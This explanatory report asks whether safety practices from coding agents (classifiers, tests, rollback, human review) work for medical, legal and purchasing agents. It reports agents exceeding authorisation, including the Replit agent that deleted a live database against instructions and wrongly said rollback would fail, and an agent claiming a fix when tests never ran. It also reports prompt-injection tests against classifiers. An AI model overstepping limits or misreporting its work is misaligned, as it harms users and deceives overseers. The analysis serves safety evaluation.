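# Do Safety Practices from Coding Agents Work for Healthcare, Legal and Procurement Agents?

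## What keeps coding agents safe, and what each practice depends on

An AI agent is a system that combines a language model with tools to take actions such as running code, changing records or sending messages. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software in a development environment, the set of programs a programmer works in. Programmers adopted agents early and in large numbers, and the best-developed safety practices for agents come from programming. A safety practice is any procedure or technical barrier, such as a permission request or a saved copy to go back to, that is meant to prevent, catch or undo an agent's harmful or mistaken actions.

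Developers have since begun to build agents that renew prescriptions, edit contracts and place orders, and it is natural to use the same practices for them. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule", because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. They offer this as a reason agents perform well at coding. Easy checking is also much of the reason people can supervise coding agents, so a practice that relies on it may stop working when agents do other kinds of work.

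### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company runs a booking website for hair salons. The website emails customers the day before their appointment, but the email gives the wrong hour on weekends when the clocks change. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the error.

Before changing any files, the agent proposes a plan: find the function that calculates local time, correct it, and add a test for the two weekends. The programmer reads the plan, edits it if necessary, and approves it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and explains why the company added it. The older method, the approval prompt, asks a person to allow or refuse each action before it runs, and people start to ignore the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Plan approval works if the danger is visible in the plan. The programmer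 can see from the plan that the agent will correct the local-time function, but not whether it will mistakenly write a minus sign in place of a plus. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. This is tolerable in software because later steps catch many of the small errors, but safety depends much more on the plan where there are no later steps.

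The agent then starts work within restricted permissions. Anthropic lets users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. For the salon fix, the agent may read all the code and edit one folder, must ask before installing anything, and cannot touch the customer database. Some products add an action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action and blocks the risky ones in place of a human approver. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only a small share of actions reach its classifier, because lists of allowed commands and the sandbox (described below) already cover many of the others. All of these controls depend on someone being able to specify what the agent may act on and which operations it may perform. That is easy for a folder, but an instruction like "Handle my travel", an example from Zhu and Cai, sets no spending limit and doesn't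 specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and Cai also note that a series of permitted actions can add up to a result that nobody would have permitted.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot reach real systems. Here the agent runs the corrected code on a copy of the website with made-up customers, and the reminders go to a dummy mailbox. The copy has to be easy to make, and close enough to the original that what works in one works in the other. Software comes close to meeting both conditions because a program is a set of files, and copying the files reproduces the program. The conditions are much harder to meet when the work concerns people. Zhu and Cai observe that replicas of live services leave out the people an action would affect, along with changing terms of service and avenues of appeal. For example, a test on a copied patient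 record doesn't show how an action would affect the patient. Most coding sandboxes also deliberately allow some network access so that the agent can fetch other people's code, and each such opening gives an attacker a way in.

Inside the sandbox, the agent checks its work. A linter scans the code for known kinds of fault without running it. A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one. For example, for an appointment at 10:00 on the last Sunday in March, the email must give the time as 10:00. Both are correctness checks, meaning automatic tests of whether a piece of work is right. They need a machine-readable standard of correctness, so somebody must be able to write down the right answer in a form that a program can compare. Even in software, that standard is incomplete. Zhu and Cai write that test suites encode only part of the behavior people want, and that tests an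 agent generates can contain the agent's own mistaken assumptions. If the agent has the wrong Sunday for the clock change, it will use that date in both the code and the test, and the test will pass. Zhu and Cai find automatic checks strongest where information sits in defined fields, such as database entries and transaction receipts. An instruction such as "Make this document accurate" cannot be reduced to one such check.

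The agent now submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code, and a colleague reviews the diff, a line-by-line display of what the agent changed (lawyers call theirs a redline). This works only if the change is small enough to read and the colleague understands it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for partly automated review, cites studies that advise against reading faster than about 200 lines an hour, and others in which large diffs made reviewers worse at finding defects. At that pace, an eleven-line fix takes three or four minutes and a 4,000-line change takes twenty hours. Review also requires someone to read the change, which is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened over 400,000 pull requests in its first two months, according to research surveyed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026),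 and most requests from agents go unreviewed. Even when someone reads the diff, it doesn't show code or a contract clause that the agent should have added but didn't.

After approval, the company sends the corrected version to one salon in a hundred, watches for complaints, and then extends it to more. This is called staged release, and it can also be used with an agent, which first handles a few cases under close review, then more cases with less review. Zhu and Cai recommend a similar progression for agents that run laboratory equipment, from simulations to inert materials to supervised trials, and finally to unattended work. The method works only if errors appear while the group is still small, so the salon fix is a bad candidate. If the company releases it in June, a hundred days without trouble would not show whether the fix works, because the clocks do not change until autumn.

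Throughout the agent's work, a log records each action, when the agent took it and the result. The log doesn't prevent harmful actions by itself, but when a salon complains, the programmer can use it to trace the complaint to a particular line of code, the session that produced it and the person who asked for it. This works only if the agent's actions pass through systems that record them and somebody can later connect a log entry with an outcome.

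The last practice is rollback, which means restoring the state that existed before an action. Programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code, and Claude Code adds its own checkpoints. Rollback has limits even on a single programmer's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding to a checkpoint restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files that it changed by running operating system commands, nor most edits by subagents (helpers to which it hands part of a job).

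Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from a small research company, set out what exact restoration takes:

- a full record of the earlier state;
- the authority to write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They tried this on small text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written in the meantime. A merging procedure kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left the decision open when they overlapped. In the salon case, only the third requirement fails. Rollback in the strict sense needs effects that stay inside the system. The company can restore the old code in a minute, but if the fix was wrong, customers already have an email with the wrong hour and some have missed their appointments. An apology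 and a free haircut are compensation, which Waghmare and Sufi distinguish from restoration.

### Seven features of the work

Four features of the work follow directly from these conditions: whether a program can check correctness, whether actions can be undone, whether the data are complete and structured, and how soon errors show up. Three more features follow from the conditions with a further step of reasoning.

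None of these practices depends on errors being mild, but every check has a miss rate, the share of dangerous or wrong actions it lets through, and the acceptable rate depends on how severe the errors are. Who bears the harm also matters. A software company that ships a bug usually loses customers, which gives it a reason to maintain its checks, whereas a patient may be harmed because someone else neglected a check.

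Unlike the local-time function, a counterparty (the other side of a transaction) may change its behavior to get past a test, and its interests may conflict with those of the person the agent acts for. Coding agents do face opponents, mainly through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In a negotiation, however, dealing with an opponent is part of the agent's job.

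Finally, approval can depend on the law. The salon company can let any employee it trusts approve the pull request, but a prescription or a court filing generally needs sign-off, meaning approval by a person who takes legal or professional responsibility for the result. That requirement limits what the agent may do alone and who may replace a tired reviewer.

| Feature | In the salon fix | Practices that lean on it most |
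|---|---|---|
| Can a program check correctness? | Yes, for any date that somebody thought to test | Linter, tests |
| Can the action be undone? | The code, yes; emails already sent, no | Rollback, staged release |
| Are the data complete and structured? | Nearly: the program is all in files | Tests, sandbox, diff, logs |
| How soon do errors show? | In seconds under test, otherwise at the next clock change | Staged release, logs |
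| How severe are they, and who bears them? | Missed haircuts; salons and their customers | All: severity sets the tolerable miss rate |
| Does someone oppose the agent? | Only an attacker who plants text or code | Permissions, sandbox, tests |
| Who may lawfully act or sign? | Anyone the company chooses | Plan approval, human review |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses a different problem, which tasks to hand to an agent in the first place, but its list of task characteristics is partly similar. It includes verifiability, reversibility, criticality and legal constraints, along with others such as cost, duration and subjectivity. It leaves out whether the agent faces an opponent and how long an error takes to show. These omissions make sense in a general scheme of delegation, but they would be weaknesses in purchasing and in medicine.

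### What agents do now, and why 0.8% is a misleading figure

Much of what agents do now resembles the salon fix. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, from the service customers use to build on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Some 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

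Anthropic lists several limits of these numbers. They cover one provider. Claude, the company's own model, assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them against customers' data. Where they could check, Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats its estimates of human oversight as an upper bound. The estimates can also miss oversight, because a person may review the result later, out of the company's sight. The labels don't separate real work from security exercises. The numbers also count calls rather than deployments, so a coding job that edits the same files forty times counts for more than an agent that finishes its work in three calls. This tilts the sample toward software, where actions are easiest to undo.

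The tilt toward software extends beyond Anthropic's customers. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that 67% served software and other IT work, and that these tools accounted for about 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months to February 2026. The public medical tools could process images but not authorize prescriptions, though Stein says private ones may do more.

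The 0.8% share of irreversible actions mostly reflects other kinds of work. If a field supplied half a percent of all calls, every one of them could be irreversible and the overall share could still be 0.8%. Even within one field, the share is a poor guide to risk. Suppose that on each job a purchasing agent makes 124 calls to search catalogs, compare prices and look up the budget, then uses the 125th to place an order that the supplier begins to fill at once. Only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends in a commitment that the agent cannot simply withdraw. Position matters too, since an early irreversible action narrows every later correction, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues in a case for agents that decline to act when unsure. The share also doesn't measure severity, because a reminder with the wrong hour and a prescription at double the dose each count as one call.

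I would also not lean hard on the word "irreversible".

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts and don't measure how often the tools are used. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the register, and 67 classed the tool's actions as harder to undo than the register had. Part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might have seen the change, and a model labeling one call at a time will often lack the information to tell.

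### What counts as transfer

A practice transfers when it keeps its protective effect in another field. Sometimes the new field can copy the practice unchanged. A spending cap on a purchasing agent works like the block on the customer database, because in both cases a machine enforces the limit whatever the agent proposes. In other cases, people have to find a different way to provide the same protection. No test suite contains the right dose for every patient, but a program might compare a prescription with a written guideline and alert the clinician when the prescription departs from the guideline.

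A safety practice can fail in a new field while looking much as it did before. A physician who approves two hundred renewals without opening a chart gets no protection from the approval prompt. For this reason, Zhu and Cai want evaluations of human oversight to measure what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the situation recovers, not just whether an approval button exists. By that standard, a vendor's assurance that a clinician or lawyer reviews everything describes the product but isn't evidence that the review works. Evidence that the practice transfers would be a count of the errors reviewers caught, compared with the errors they missed.

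## How well the practices work in coding itself

Counts of caught and missed errors exist for coding agents, and the most detailed ones concern Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a setting in which an action classifier takes over most approvals from the user, and the company has since published several rounds of results. These counts are probably the best public evidence that a safety practice for agents works, but most of them come from the company that sells the agent. The evidence on tests and rollback is thinner, consisting mainly of two preprints from November 2026 and one incident in which a database was deleted.

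### Which actions get a check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run immediately. They include actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or searching for a word, and any that the user has chosen to always allow. While auto mode is on, the system suspends the user's broadest permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python script, because they would allow nearly anything.

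The second tier, edits to files inside the project folder, also skips the classifier. Checking each one would slow down ordinary programming, and version control lets a person review the edits later. The classifier judges everything in the third tier, which covers all other actions, including operating system commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder, and jobs for subagents.

On the salon website, the agent reads the local-time function and rewrites it without any check. The classifier checks commands such as those that send trial reminders or access the customer database.

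The exemption for edits makes sense because a changed file usually does nothing until somebody runs it, so a person has time to review it first. However, most pull requests from coding agents go unreviewed. As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists some exceptions to the exemption. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier, which should also stop the agent from adding code to the shared copy if running that code would leak passwords or other secrets.

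The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage rarely runs.

The classifier's input is a more unusual choice. It includes the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It excludes the agent's explanations, so they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. It also excludes the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened, so instructions an attacker plants there can't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. Anthropic tried including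 the missing material, and the classifier did worse. Anthropic also tried including only the actions, which gave the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This rule is meant for cases like one in the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Approvals must be specific for the same reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" does not authorize the agent to run a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code, unless the user also names the branch.

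A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the transcript at each check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For users who need a guarantee, the documentation recommends a fixed deny rule, like the block on the customer database.

### What the classifier caught in March

For its March 2026 results, Anthropic ran the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, used to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that a check blocks or flags. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent understood the task but went beyond what the user had allowed. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send private data to outsiders.

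| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about one action in twelve to one in 250, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

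In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. More knowledge of software would not have helped much, because the difficulty was deciding what a vague instruction permits. The same difficulty will come up in any office where people give instructions in ordinary language.

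Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier catches about eight of the ten. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one block in six stops something dangerous. Ten is an assumption, and the ratio gets worse if the number is lower. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would catch it about 80% of the time and still block about 40 harmless ones.

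A person who had to review all of those blocks might soon start approving the actions without checking them, much as clinicians dismiss alerts in medical software. Claude Code mostly avoids this by telling the agent that the action was refused, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. The system goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false block in coding therefore usually leads to just one retry, but it would be more serious if a patient were waiting for the action.

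### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would have caught instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this from August. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. They knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. (The command never ran.)

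The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. The other 110 got past both. Using the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. But fatigue doesn't explain why the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so cutting the number of prompts might help less than hoped.

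Anthropic's figures from ordinary use fit with this, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. Users approve 97% of single prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, but they also reject plans to ask for a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the system to stop asking about a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

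The August experiment deserves somewhat less weight for three reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when Claude Code runs longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code. Someone whose own files are at risk probably reads more closely, but the experiment does not show how much more. The planted command was also clearly dangerous and may have had little to do with the task, which makes it easier to catch with a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Real overeager actions grow out of the task and are harder to spot.

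Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic advises manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people follow this advice, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group and makes manual approval look worse than it is.

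Some outside firms have tested the classifier at Anthropic's invitation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with no added safeguards.

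In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the system with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported from ordinary work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, would like to believe that Anthropic has solved prompt injection in Claude Code, but he wants more independent confirmation.

The classifier is very likely an improvement for the typical user, who clicks through the prompts, but the case for it is much weaker for a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that the switch was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, since most of the people it measured were not careful.

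### When the tests pass and the code is wrong

The classifier only checks whether the agent is allowed to take an action. Programmers rely on tests to check whether the resulting code is correct.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces several repairs by coding agents from the edit to the test result. One repair was in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and a "flush" sends whatever is waiting. The flush command on one Django component had no effect, and the agent was asked to fix it. The agent instead made the component flush after every piece of text it wrote, and the command still did not work.

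The test for this bug writes some text, gives the flush command, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. The writing had triggered one, so the test passed. The additional official tests that Gao had chosen also passed. However, outputs that accept text but cannot flush had worked before the repair and now caused an error.

Another Django repair broke a function that the test program needs to start. The two requested sets of tests never ran, but the agent reported the bug as fixed. A person can easily tell a test that never started from one that passed, but only by reading the record.

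Gao used two fairly small models and chose cases in order to explain them, so the study doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. Some of the faulty repairs would also have failed the project's wider set of existing tests. Most software projects can easily run the whole set as a precaution, and not just the tests named in the task, but a field without a large stock of tests can't do this.

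*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a larger study, measures how often mistakes go uncaught when nobody checks the agent's work. It turns the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade each result, but the agent never learns the grade. The study covers ten models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

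The agents succeeded about 95% of the time when given single requests on code known to be correct. In the chains, their final code passed every hidden test 51% of the time, and they achieved this without a mistake along the way in only 39% of chains. Some drop is expected, because an agent with a 95% chance on each of twenty independent requests gets all twenty right only 36% of the time.

The more important finding is that an unnoticed mistake makes agents more likely to fail the next request. Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents the same request twice, once on top of the agent's own faulty code and once on top of the developers' correct code at the same point in the project. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code. When their earlier code was correct, they did nearly as well as on the developers' code, so the extra failures came from the unnoticed mistakes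 and not from building on agent-written code.

The agents wrote and ran their own tests before handing in their work, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The wrong Sunday in the salon example was one such mistake.

Asking a second agent to review the work doesn't solve this. When Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge finished code, half of it right and half wrong, the models were correct 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. The reviewing agents had less information than a colleague in a real company might, but a company that plans to replace human reviewers with a second model should first measure how accurately that model reviews work.

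A little outside information did help. When the agent received one message after each failure, saying only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In further trials with two of the models, naming the failing test once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. However, the agents also broke more things that had been working.

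All the projects are in Python, many are small, and AI models wrote the task descriptions, which no person has yet reviewed, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the repairs depended on a reliable signal that something was wrong. Hidden tests provide that signal in the benchmark, but in much other work it has to come from a person who has noticed the mistake.

### Rollback and the production database

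Version control can undo a bad edit to code, but a company's live data usually sits in a database that version control doesn't cover. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried it and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

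The agent disobeyed a plain instruction to change nothing, and Replit responded by adding a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. An agent's own account of what it can and cannot undo is also poor evidence. If Lemkin had believed the agent's statement about rollback, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

Restoring a backup also erases whatever people have added since, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's trials, and some losses in software can't be reversed with a backup. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. According to the company, the classifier stopped the commands. If work had been lost, a rollback could not have recovered the computing time already spent on it.

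Isolation has failed as well: in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test environment.

### From code to other office work

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The apps include Claude Cowork, which does general office work. It organizes files, prepares spreadsheets, operates websites, and uses connectors to reach other services such as email. The change extends the classifier from programming, where Anthropic measured it, to work for which the company has published no comparable results. The company states that the August data apply specifically to Claude Code.

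Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that findings from the coding tests helped strengthen auto mode across its products. It also warns that the check can miss risky actions, but gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for office work. The Trajectory Labs test comes closest to measuring this, since it included tasks on websites and attacks aimed at fraud and password theft. But it ran in Claude Code with browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built, and it measured resistance to attackers, not ordinary office mistakes such as sending the right document to the wrong client.

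The other evidence comes from customers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, describes three companies that use the setting, including Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that has given Claude Code to all 550 employees. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of sessions included a block, and Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the classifier is working. That may be right, but five of the six blocks in the worked example above were false alarms, so the number of blocks is weak evidence until someone checks how many were justified.

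Three customers use auto mode for most of their work but take back control when a mistake would reach someone else or be hard to undo. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

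Anthropic's rules for its products are similar. Its guide to Cowork advises users to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, for work that involves money, messages in their name or important files. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the version that operates a web browser, goes further and prohibits purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions in every mode. A flat prohibition is simple and requires no judgment about consent, but it doesn't work for a company that wants an agent to buy things.

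The design also changes between coding and office work. In Claude Code, edits skip the classifier because version control keeps the old version. Email and ordering systems have no such general record. In Cowork, a connector's tool can skip the classifier if the user has set it to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive, for example because it deletes data. A tool that places orders deletes nothing, so its maker might well leave it unmarked, and a wrong order would then go out without the classifier checking it.

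Claude Code has a different default for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Their sessions start in manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's documentation. Their programmers therefore begin with the kind of approval prompt shown to the August testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

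## Automatic checks on clinicians' decisions in Kenya

Hospitals have long used software to check doctors' decisions, the reverse of an approval prompt, where a person checks what a machine proposes. When a doctor enters a prescription, a program interrupts if the order conflicts with the patient's allergies, kidney function or other drugs. These medication alerts are the closest thing in medicine to a linter, and doctors dismiss most of them. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, tried to improve on them with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during the visit. Two large studies have measured its effects.

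### Why doctors dismiss medication alerts

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss the warning and keep the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) put the rate for drug-allergy alerts in current systems at over 90%.

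Many of the alerts are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts (63.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate) but much less consistently right to dismiss kidney alerts (27% to 87.5%). In one intensive care study, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

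The underlying problem is low specificity, or a high false-alarm rate. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined a year of allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts. The prescribed drug was the one listed in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of alerts, and the others concerned a related drug. In 70% of all alerts, the patient had already taken the prescribed drug at some point.

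Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect such an alert and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. If they had weighed each alert, they would presumably have hesitated more over a possible anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) than over an itch. They had probably stopped reading the alerts, though the figures don't prove it, because many of the severe warnings may have been false as well. This is alert fatigue, which resembles the approval fatigue seen in programmers. Légat and colleagues note that fatigue with one kind of alert can make doctors less responsive to other kinds.

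One remedy is for the program to interrupt the doctor only for the most dangerous conflicts and show the other alerts as quiet notices. This depends on the program ranking the dangers correctly, since the doctor may not read a quiet notice about a serious problem.

### How AI Consult checks a note

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own. Penda's first automatic check, in 2019 and 2020, was close to a linter. It used fixed decision trees to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, with help from other quality programs. But the rules covered few conditions. A 2024 version used a language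 model, which could comment on anything, but clinicians had to click a button to get its comments and did so in only about 60% of visits.

The 2025 version runs without being asked:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic health record, such as the main complaint, test orders, diagnosis or medications.
2. When the clinician leaves the field, the system sends everything written so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The instructions sent with it summarize treatment guidelines and describe the clinics, with examples of what deserves each color.
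3. The model returns green, yellow or red, with a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a checkmark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.
5. If the clinician changes the entry, the check runs again. The clinician can also leave everything as it was.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low hemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anemia. The clinician had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnosis.

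Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Penda also added a green checkmark, because without one clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

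AI Consult differs from a linter in two ways. A linter applies fixed rules, so the same code always gets the same warning, but one clinician complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". More importantly, a linter reads the program itself, while AI Consult reads a description of the patient and can't flag a symptom that the clinician never noticed or wrote down. Staff filed twelve patient safety reports during the 2025 study, and in three of them the tool could not have helped, mostly because the record lacked the necessary detail.

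AI Consult takes no actions, so it isn't an agent. It is relevant here because an agent that prescribes would need a similar check. A false alarm is also more disruptive in a clinic than in Claude Code, because it distracts a clinician who is with a patient.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, meaning it checked the notes and logged its results but showed the clinicians nothing. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits, although the visit counts in their table add up to 39,579. They call this a quality improvement study, and it observed routine care rather than following a formal trial protocol.

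A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. That works out to treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so by the panel's standard, about half the treatment plans made with the tool still contained a meaningful error.

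The ratings also give a rough idea of how good the check was. The next table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last color AI Consult gave (in shadow mode, the color it would have shown).

| Part of the visit | Last color red | Last color yellow | Last color green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
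| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Diagnoses and treatments with a red light had errors more often than those with a green light. But physicians found an error in a third of the treatments with a green light, and none in about a third of those left red. For the choice of tests, the color did not help predict errors. Some of this mismatch comes from disagreement among the physicians, who agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error. A software test, by contrast, gives a standard that two people can read the same way.

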